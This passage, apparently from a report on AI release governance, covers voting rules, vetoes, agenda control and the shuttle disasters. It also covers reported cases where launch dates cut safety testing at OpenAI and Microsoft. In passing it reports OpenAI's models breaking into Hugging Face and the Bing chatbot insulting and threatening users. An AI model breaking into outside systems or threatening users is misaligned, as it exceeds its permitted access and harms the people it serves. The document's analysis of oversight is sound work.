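High stakes make a doubtful reviewer more likely to object. If the highest acceptable risk is 1%, one doubtful reviewer among five should still object, because the risk is 2.5%. But if she were one of ten and trusted the other nine to vote honestly, she would put the risk at about 0.05% and approve. On a large panel where each member has a veto, a doubtful reviewer may therefore approve even when a mistake would be very harmful.

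Sah and Stiglitz found, more reassuringly, that under fairly mild conditions each member does best to follow her own evidence. But they let members choose only between following their evidence and voting against it. This leaves out members who approve regardless of their evidence, who cause the problem for juries.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Participants in groups of three or six each received a private clue that was right 70% of the time, then voted on which of two possibilities, standing for guilt and innocence, was true. When conviction requires a unanimous vote and there is no discussion, the theory predicts that people whose clue points to innocence will still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. Participants did so 36% and 48%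 of the time, respectively.

People did vote against their own evidence, but in the larger groups they did so less often than predicted. The difference matters because, under unanimity, a group convicts an innocent defendant only if every member votes to convict. If people with incriminating clues always voted to convict, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant about 19% of the time at the predicted rate of voting against evidence and about 7% at the observed rate. Contrary to the theory's most surprising claim, groups in the experiment made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

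### What discussion changes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors vote without talking to each other, and a single vote against conviction acquits the defendant. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) considers what happens if jurors can communicate, or if a split vote leads to a mistrial. In either case, jurors can have good reason to vote honestly under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoids errors better than any other rule.

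Both changes have counterparts in a safety review. Reviewers can explain what they found before anyone votes, and an objection can send the model back for more testing, much as a mistrial leaves the question open. A reviewer has less reason to withhold an objection if she thinks it will lead to another week of tests than if she thinks it will end the project.

If the five reviewers share all their evidence and one of them has doubts, everyone can see that the risk is about 2.5%. If they also agree on the threshold, they agree on whether to release the model, so the voting rule doesn't affect the result. But suppose the safety officer wants to stop the release at a 1% risk and the head of product only at 9%. The head of product then has a reason to keep quiet about a private worry, because mentioning it could persuade the others to stop a release that the head of product still wants.

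In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different decisions. Discussion greatly reduced those differences and improved decisions under every rule. When other experimenters made communication costly, the differences returned. Reviewers facing a launch deadline may also have little time to talk, so a company can't assume that discussion will make up for a poor voting rule.

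The voting rule also affects how long a committee deliberates. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled a committee that can vote at any time or continue to collect information. In their model, impatient members could cut deliberation short more easily under majority rule than under rules that required broader agreement. For example, three people who want to launch can outvote two who want another week of tests. Stricter rules led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, though the extra time is itself a drawback.

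Feddersen was less optimistic about unanimity. He told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that it did not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought. His doubt is about whether people speak openly, while Chan and colleagues' result is about how long they keep gathering information. A committee could spend an extra month on tests while one member still keeps a worry private.

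### Approval in sequence and release by any one company

Companies often ask people to approve a release one after another, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy. The release goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it. Five reviewers in a chain block the same models as five who each have a veto, but they do less work because a rejected model goes no further. In the example, together they average fewer than four reviews per model instead of five.

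However, a chain is slow. If each review takes a week, a model that passes all five needs five weeks instead of the one it would need if the reviewers worked at the same time. A chain can also weaken independence, since the fifth person knows four colleagues have already approved. The calculations assume this doesn't affect her judgement.

Sah and Stiglitz use the term "polyarchy" for the opposite arrangement, in which any one unit can approve a project. With five reviewers, only a unanimous objection stops the model, so the group blocks just 8% of unsafe models. A company could create a polyarchy by accident if it let a product team take a rejected model to another approver. Sah and Stiglitz suggested in an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), that the conditions in which polyarchies do better are the more plausible ones. That may be right for ordinary investments,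 where a bad project loses a limited amount of money and rejecting a good one wastes an opportunity. It is much less convincing when one bad project could harm millions of people.

The AI industry as a whole resembles a polyarchy, because each company can release a model even if every competitor thinks it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides, even if all of them have good intentions. For example, many people could have brought European rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a few in 1859 believing they would do little harm.

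In one model, several people estimate the value of an action, and each acts if her estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

A good internal rule achieves less when other companies don't use it. Suppose five companies each train a similar unsafe model, and each asks five independent reviewers of its own whether to release it. The chance that at least one company releases its model is about 85% if they all use majority rule and about 5% if they all give their reviewers vetoes. If four companies use vetoes and the fifth uses majority rule, the chance is about 35%, and nearly all of that comes from the fifth company.

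Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone share information, vote as a group, or demand more evidence before acting. In one version of their model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. A company could demand more evidence of itself without any agreement with its competitors. If four others have held back similar models, it should ask what they might have seen that it missed. Their decisions are weaker evidence that it missed something if they held back because they lacked computing power or their models weren't ready.

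The authors also point out that the same curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides for the group, which is why the five reviewers block 41% of safe models. A strict veto inside a company can therefore stop too many releases, while the freedom of every company to act alone can allow too many.

Critics doubt that unilateral action has usually been bad. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support a general rule against it, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its criticism. Scientists and dissidents have often done good by ignoring the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, though most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people in the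 past may have deferred to authority too much, so a mistaken tendency to act alone could have offset that error. This reasoning gives little support to AI releases, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to act, but it does support a reviewer who has lost an internal vote and is considering telling the public.

### Advisory groups and joint approval

No public data show how well these rules work inside AI companies. To compare them, researchers would need the unpublished votes, the company's final decisions, and evidence of the harm that withheld models would have done, which nobody can observe directly. The theory can show which facts matter, but the real rates could be far from 60% and 10%.

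The effect of an advisory group such as OpenAI's depends on how the chief executive treats its objections. Suppose any of five advisers can flag a model by objecting, and the chief executive overrules half of the flags at random. The company then blocks about 49% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. But a chief executive who can recognise false alarms might improve on a strict veto. If she overrules 80% of the mistaken flags and only 10% of the correct ones, the company blocks 89% of unsafe models and 8% of safe ones, almost the same as if it required two objections to block a model.

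The case for an advisory group therefore depends on whether the chief executive can tell false alarms from real ones. If she overrules objections mainly when a launch is urgent, she will release unsafe models more often, because a launch's urgency is no indication of the model's danger. A company could test her judgment by recording each objection she overrules and counting a year later how many were right.

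The most natural reading of Anthropic's rules is that they require joint approval, which gives the chief executive and the safety officer a veto each. If both examine the evidence independently and are as accurate as the five reviewers, they block 84% of unsafe models and 19% of safe ones. If the chief executive just trusts the safety officer, the figures fall to 60% and 10%, because the second signature adds no information. The safety officer might also review less carefully, expecting the chief executive to catch anything serious. They can reduce this risk by each writing down a view before seeing the other's.

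A single safety officer with a veto blocks 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones if she relies only on her own judgement. A majority of five independent reviewers blocks 68% of unsafe models and 0.9% of safe ones. How well a veto works depends on the information the officer has. If she hears all five reviewers and stops a release when two of them object, she would block 91% of unsafe models.

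### Should safety staff have a binding veto?

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the trial version that OpenAI published in December 2023, argued for binding vetoes. It criticized OpenAI for treating decisions to proceed and decisions to halt symmetrically. Under its proposal, a risky release, or a decision to continue training past a checkpoint, would require approval from the technical safety team, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. Each would also have an emergency button to stop everything until people had time to think.

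The threshold D/(D + L) supports this asymmetry. If a harmful release costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, the threshold is about 1%, so one credible objection can be enough to stop the release. A chief executive who counts only the company's own losses will set the threshold too high. If the company would pay for $1 billion of the $10 billion in damage, she will use 9% and approve a model with a 2.5% chance of being unsafe, a release that a safety officer with a veto could block.

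But a safety officer can have the opposite bias. People will blame the officer for a disaster but may never notice the benefits they lose to a delay. If the officer counts only a tenth of the harm from delay, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Even five independent approvals leave a risk of 0.2%, so the officer would never approve anything. Some of the harm from that caution would fall on users, such as hospitals waiting for a tool that finds flaws in their computer systems.

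Four separate vetoes make false alarms more common. If each group were as accurate as one of the five reviewers, the four together would block 97% of unsafe models and 34% of safe ones. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* addressed part of this problem by distinguishing between disagreeing with a release and vetoing it. If each group vetoed 40% of unsafe models and only 2% of safe ones, the four together would block 87% and 8%. Using the veto sparingly is useful only if people don't become so reluctant to use it that they stay silent about serious dangers.

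The response also compared OpenAI's structure to the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned against the launch but could not forbid it. The comparison supports giving power to the people who understand the danger. It also shows why it matters who holds a veto, because NASA asked the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets for its approval, and the company's managers gave it after overruling their own engineers.

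A veto also does little if the chief executive can give it to someone who seldom objects. The board would protect it better by appointing the officer who holds it and requiring board approval for any dismissal. Even then, the officer would get most of the evidence from staff who report to the chief executive.

Requiring four approvals also spreads responsibility, a problem a company avoids by making one executive accountable. Giving each group a different question can reduce this. It would also make the groups' mistakes more independent, since they would not all be reading the same summary and giving the same general opinion.

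A temporary veto would meet some of the objections on both sides. Any two reviewers could stop a release for two weeks, and only the board could shorten or extend the pause. This limits the delay from a false alarm and gives an outvoted reviewer time to find better evidence. The company would have to use the two weeks to investigate the objection, because a pause without testing would not make an unsafe model any safer.

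## What the chair and the facilitator control

A voting rule or a veto takes effect only when someone asks the group to decide. By then, one person may have chosen the meeting date, the evidence the group sees and the wording of the question. The same person may later write the only account of the discussion that the chief executive reads.

The chair leads the group and may also have the power to settle its disagreements. A facilitator runs the process, for example by circulating documents and making sure everyone speaks, but has no say in the result. An assigned challenger, often called a devil's advocate, argues against the conclusion the group seems to be heading for. Companies often combine these roles, so a chair who wants the launch may also decide when the objectors have had enough time.

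### How running a meeting can change its result

Suppose three reviewers must choose between a public release, a limited release to trusted customers and a month's delay. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers limited release, then delay, then public release. The third prefers delay, then public release, then limited release, because she thinks a limited release would tie up the monitoring staff and teach the company little. Two of the three prefer public release to limited release, two prefer limited release to delay, and two prefer delay to public release.

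If the chair compares two options at a time and drops the loser, the order of the votes can decide the outcome. A chair who wants a public release first holds a vote between a trusted-customer release and a delay. The trusted-customer release wins, then loses to public release. A chair who wants a delay starts with public release against the trusted-customer release. Public release wins, then loses to delay. The order matters only because the third reviewer likes the trusted-customer release least. If she had preferred it to public release, it would have won in any order.

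The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine used this kind of power on a flying club that was choosing which aircraft to buy. As they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they designed the order of the votes, and the club chose the fleet that Plott and Levine wanted. In later experiments with student committees, the agenda strongly influenced the result but did not always determine it.

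The meeting date also affects how easily a reviewer can ask for more tests. If the group meets three weeks before a launch, she can ask for another week of tests without delaying the launch. If it meets the day before, the same request postpones the launch, and she has to justify the delay as well as the tests.

A chair can also mislead a group with accurate numbers. In the invented case of the company with a Tuesday launch, the monitoring system missed 12 of 60 attacks that red-teamers had spread over several accounts. Suppose it also missed 50 of 1,000 attacks from single accounts. The chair could truthfully report that the system caught 94% of all attacks without revealing that it missed a fifth of the multi-account attacks, the kind a careful attacker would use.

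Which side bears the burden of proof can matter more than any of this. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm. The company will hold the model back if the launch team has to show that the chance is below 1%, but release it if the objectors have to show that the model is more likely than not to cause serious harm. By the threshold formula D/(D + L), requiring a 50% chance of harm to stop a release makes sense only if a needless delay is as bad as a harmful release. A chair who asks "can you prove it's dangerous?" has therefore made a large assumption about how bad each mistake would be, perhaps without noticing.

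The person who runs the discussion also decides whom to question again. A chair can ask the worried reviewer for more detail but accept a colleague's "looks fine to me". Anthropic did something similar in its staff survey, where it followed up only on the worrying answers.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI discloses the most about its chair. It expects people to take turns leading the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and settling its disagreements. Rotation keeps one person from gaining lasting control over what the group discusses. But OpenAI doesn't specify how often the chair changes, and a new chair may not know which arguments earlier product teams have tried. The SAG consists of leaders from across the company, so a chair may also have other work that depends on the launch.

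OpenAI's fast track covers rare cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because staff have learned something new about a model's safety. The SAG then processes the report urgently, and the chair is supposed to coordinate with leadership on any immediate response. The procedure is meant to speed up protection and doesn't justify hurrying a product launch. OpenAI doesn't set a time limit for it or specify which steps the SAG may skip.

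Under OpenAI's written rules, the SAG must be confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk before it recommends deployment, so an undecided group should ask for more evidence. In a meeting, a chair could still reverse this burden of proof by asking the doubters to justify each new test, especially since the framework calls for the group's requests to be targeted and non-disruptive.

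OpenAI names no facilitator or assigned challenger. The nearest equivalent is an outside expert. The SAG may ask one for an independent opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to. The company's record of the SAG's reasoning would not necessarily include a dissenting member's reasons.

At Anthropic, the internal reviewers who comment on draft Risk Reports are closer to challengers, but unlike a devil's advocate, who must object, they can conclude that a draft is sound. Anthropic also included a review by its own model, Claude, in the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report. A model may well spot gaps in an argument, but its assessment is weak evidence about whether similar models are trustworthy.

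### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Whoever prepares the evidence has much of a facilitator's power, even without attending the meeting. For example, the duties of OpenAI's head of preparedness, as advertised in December 2025, included developing threat models, running capability evaluations, setting thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Aleksander Madry had held the post until OpenAI reassigned him in mid-2024. Two senior executives then took over the work, but one left the company and the other moved to recruiting.

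In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). On 17 August, news sites picked up a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The company reportedly called the change "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

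OpenAI denied this the next day. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and added that it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin noted that both sides agreed that different leaders now covered different subjects, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

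The public evidence doesn't show whether the people who do this work still form a team. For a safety review, it matters more whether someone still considers the results from different subjects together. A model slightly below the threshold in both cybersecurity and self-improvement might worry a person who sees both results, even though each specialist reports a pass. Constantin's original article claimed that no single team now had an overall view. On OpenAI's account, Jain could consider the results together, though as head of safety she has many other duties. The Preparedness Framework doesn't settle who does this, because it doesn't name a team to write the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report.

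### The Challenger teleconference

The best-documented example of these powers is a teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986, before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch. NASA staff in Florida and Alabama spoke with Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers later took testimony from many of the participants. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and Thiokol's engineers worried that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal in time.

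Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past one of the seals. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained the danger, and Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, argued that the data were inconclusive because gas had also leaked on a warm day. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and objected to adding a new temperature rule the night before a launch.

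Joseph Kilminster, another Thiokol vice-president, asked for five minutes to talk privately. The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot that the leaking gas had left, but both gave up when the managers didn't respond. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

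Kilminster rejoined the call and read out the new recommendation. NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA staff had not heard the private discussion, so the silence sounded like agreement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it. The officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still did. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

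Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove that a launch was safe. Lund told the commission that they had tried to prove the booster would fail and couldn't. The engineers did not know that it would fail, but the usual practice would not have required them to know.

The choice of evidence also weakened their case. The participants compared only flights with O-ring damage, which had happened at both low and high temperatures. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four of the coldest launches and on only three of the other twenty. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all of the four coldest is:

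(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

That is about 1 in 300. The figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the evidence is still far from inconclusive.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes part of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that managers and engineers had together come to accept O-ring damage over several years, and that NASA's culture required numbers the engineers didn't have. If she is right, the burden of proof matters more, because well-intentioned people following their normal rules could still reach a disastrous decision.

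### Columbia and NASA's independent authority

In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* struck its left wing during launch. Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team that managed the mission, stopped the request after she could not find anyone who had formally required the pictures. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

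The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had once again been required to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also noted that Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, was due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if the foam was a serious danger. A reviewer who wants a longer test of an AI model can be in the same position as the engineers if the chair asks for proof of danger before approving the test that could provide it.

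The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, approve any exceptions to them and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. NASA set one up under its chief engineer and later divided the work among separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Under NASA's project rules, a person who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent, which goes to higher management.

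This system was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely. The technical staff had no final veto, but unlike the officials who approved the *Challenger* launch, Griffin knew who disagreed and why, and the public soon learned too.

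### Facts that only one person knows

*Challenger*'s engineers at least raised their concerns in the meeting, but in many groups the important fact never comes up. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good traits and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

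When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In another version, each student learned all four of A's bad traits but only two of the good ones, with a different pair for each student. Each also learned all of B's good traits but only one of the bad ones. Together, the members of each group still had all the information, but only 24% of these groups chose A. Most chose B, the candidate most members had preferred before they talked.

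Chance explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, a fact that n people know will come up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3, a fact that all four people know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. If a longer discussion raises p to 0.8, the figures become 99.8% and 80%. A chair who closes a discussion early therefore mainly misses facts that only one person knows.

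Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only some members knew. Those that shared more of the latter made better decisions.

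The person leading a discussion can help bring out facts that only one member knows. James Larson and colleagues (1996) recorded teams of doctors and medical students diagnosing cases after each member had seen different information. The team leaders repeated more facts than anyone else and, as the discussion went on, increasingly repeated those that only one member had known. Dennis Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups discussed more of these facts when everyone knew who was the expert on what.

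### Real and assigned dissent

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate so that somebody will always object. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this practice with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They tried three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the person's actual opinion. People thought of more and better solutions with a real dissenter than with any of the three. One likely reason is that people treat an assigned objection as a performance and can answer it without reconsidering their own view.

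Assigned challengers can still be useful. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate did better than those that simply received an expert's recommendation. A company with no real dissenter may therefore gain from assigning a challenger, but it should not let that person replace an employee who believes the model is dangerous.

A dissenter can help even when she is wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave groups a similar problem, with the information divided among their members. Groups whose members initially disagreed solved it more often, even if nobody had started with the right answer. Disagreement made them discuss the evidence for longer. A chair who sees that every reviewer favours release before the meeting starts has a reason to invite someone who doesn't.

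### What a company could do differently

The experiments support asking each reviewer for a written view before the discussion, but it matters what those views contain. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who first learned what the others preferred paid less attention to the information they then received. A facilitator could therefore circulate the reviewers' facts first, especially those that only one reviewer knows, and hold back the recommendations until everyone has read the facts. In the Tuesday launch, every reviewer would then learn about the 12 missed attacks before any of them heard that the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

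Before the results arrive, the chair should also write down who has to prove what, and to what standard. If the group changes this later, it should record the change and the reason. Thiokol's managers reversed the burden of proof in half an hour, which would have been harder if someone had had to announce the change.

When some participants leave to talk privately, any of them who had objected beforehand should give their own views when the group returns. The chair should ask them by name, because "does anyone disagree?" requires a junior engineer to interrupt her own managers in front of a customer. Whoever makes the go/no-go decision should then receive each dissent in the dissenter's own words and be told what evidence would change the dissenter's mind.

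Safety reviews at AI companies differ from these experiments. The students usually had less than an hour, an invented problem with a known best answer, and no career at stake. Reviewers at a lab may have weeks and long written reports, which should make it easier to notice a fact that only one person knows. But they are also much more specialised than the students, so more of the important facts may be known to only one person at the start, and a reviewer who objects may annoy the people who decide on her promotion. The shuttle meetings were closer to a launch review in their stakes and pressures, but investigators studied them because the flights ended in disaster. Equally flawed meetings may have come before many safe flights.

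A company could easily test these practices by giving two panels the same file on an old model, with a known flaw described in only one reviewer's papers, and having just one panel exchange written facts before the discussion. Twenty such exercises would show roughly how often each method brings the flaw into the discussion, but not whether people write honestly when the launch is real. A written dissent can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes one, and staff who sense this may soften their objections.

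## Cases where a release date shortened or overrode a review

A chair who hurries a discussion is often trying to meet a launch date that someone else chose. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI. The pressure to launch on time affected how long staff tested a model, which version they tested, or how seriously others took their doubts.

### How a launch date affects a review

Testing comes near the end of a project, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it. Suppose a company allows four weeks to train a model and four weeks to test it. If training runs three weeks over and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose three quarters of their time and have one week left.

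Announcing the date before the results arrive also makes waiting more expensive. Under the threshold formula D/(D + L), a company that would lose $100 million from a needless delay (D) and $10 billion from a harmful release (L) should hold a model back if its risk of causing serious harm exceeds about 1%. If customers and journalists already expect the launch, the delay might cost $500 million, which raises the threshold to about 5%. The company would now release a model with a 3% risk, which it would have held back before the announcement. It could have avoided the extra cost by announcing the date after the sign-off.

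Developers often keep changing a model while testers work on an earlier copy, so the testers may spend weeks on a model that nobody will use. If they insist on the final version, they get less time with it. A reasonable compromise is to test the early copy in depth and repeat a smaller set of tests on the final one, provided someone checks what changed in between.

A company can save even more time by deciding that a model doesn't need a full review. In a 2023 statement on AI governance, which CyberScoop quotes, OpenAI said it would prioritise testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A model that equals a competitor's best would not qualify. Marginal-risk clauses can loosen review requirements in a similar way. A series of small updates can also avoid review. If a company reviews only updates that raise a model's test scores by at least 10%, ten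 updates of 4% each would raise them by 48% without a review. The company could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version its staff reviewed instead of the last one released.

Evidence of demand is usually numerical, such as ratings, sign-ups and forecast revenue, but evidence of harm may be one tester's unease or a failure that staff saw twice and couldn't reproduce. Managers may then ask the tester to prove that the model is dangerous, while nobody asks the product team to prove that people who like the model today will be better off in a month. Thiokol's managers similarly asked engineers to prove that launching *Challenger* was unsafe.

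### A test of GPT-4 in India, 2022

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its largest investor, Microsoft, was building a chatbot on the model for the Bing search engine. The two companies had a joint "deployment safety board", whose job was to review new models for major risks before the public could use them.

In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing with users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. By this account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Kokotajlo complained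 more broadly that procedures like board approval rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's claim that it had tested an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article, which made the denial look important. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, cites a later confirmation that someone at Microsoft had run the test without approval. The New Yorker reached the same conclusion in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews and a review of internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of that investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft went ahead after OpenAI had advised against the test. The accounts may share some sources, but the main claim no longer depends on Kokotajlo.

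The Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users within days of its launch in February 2023, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into a search engine, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

The trial exposed people to the model without telling them, and the board's job was to decide whether the model was ready for that. A trial in one country can still be a careful way to find problems before a worldwide launch. The board could not enforce its decision because Microsoft already had the model and the computers to run it. A company could enforce such decisions by building its systems so that staff can't switch a model on for users until someone has recorded a sign-off.

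### One week for GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The model was an early test of the company's Preparedness Framework, which was still in its trial version. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, the preparedness team had one week to test for catastrophic risks, and some safety staff felt pressure to rush to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person familiar with the events told the Post that the company had "basically failed at the process".

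A company representative who worked on preparedness gave the newspaper a more favourable account. The team knew in April that time would be short, so it rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It also agreed with senior executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The representative thought the week was enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the schedule had been tight and that the team didn't want to repeat it. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the newspaper that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. Her reply also appears in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*.

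GPT-4o was also tested outside that week. OpenAI's submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months before release. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teamers worked on versions from different stages of training, while the preparedness team had a week for its own tests close to launch.

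The fallback was a good idea because it let OpenAI keep its date without having to release whatever it had finished last, and it gave the tests a chance to change the outcome. But it would have worked only if a week was enough to notice something alarming and someone had time to think about it. According to the representative, the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. That August, OpenAI published a system card that rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release. Nothing public suggests that another month of tests would have changed the rating, but users couldn't read the company's reasons for it until three months after the launch.

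Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling far more advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, the month of the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. His complaint was about the company's priorities in general and doesn't show what happened during the week of testing.

### From months to days, April 2025

People judged later reviews against the review of GPT-4. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) draws on interviews with some of the 50 academics and experts OpenAI hired to attack the model over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, connected the model to scientific papers and other new sources of information and got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Testers need time to build that kind of setup.

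In April 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, with some getting less than a week (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats one current tester's view that the company should be getting more cautious as its models improve. Some researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. A person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

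The newspaper also reported that staff often ran safety tests on earlier versions of the models. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a blog post by Borgmann, highlights the same point. OpenAI answered that these versions were practically identical to the ones it released. It attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient methods, including automated tests, and said it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework, published a few days after the article.

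The comparison with GPT-4 is partly unfair, because OpenAI used those six months to improve the model's safety training as well as to test it, and GPT-4 was a much larger advance than many later models. Automation can also replace a lot of human time. If 50 people each try 40 attacks a day for 125 working days, they make 250,000 attempts, and software that makes 100,000 attempts a day would pass that total on the third day. But the software may repeat the same few ideas, and repetition would not lead it to connect the model to a library of chemistry papers, as White did. Automation therefore addresses the complaint about time well where staff already know what to look for, but it does much less to address the complaint about biological weapons, because tests of whether a model helps a person in a laboratory can take weeks however many computers a company owns.

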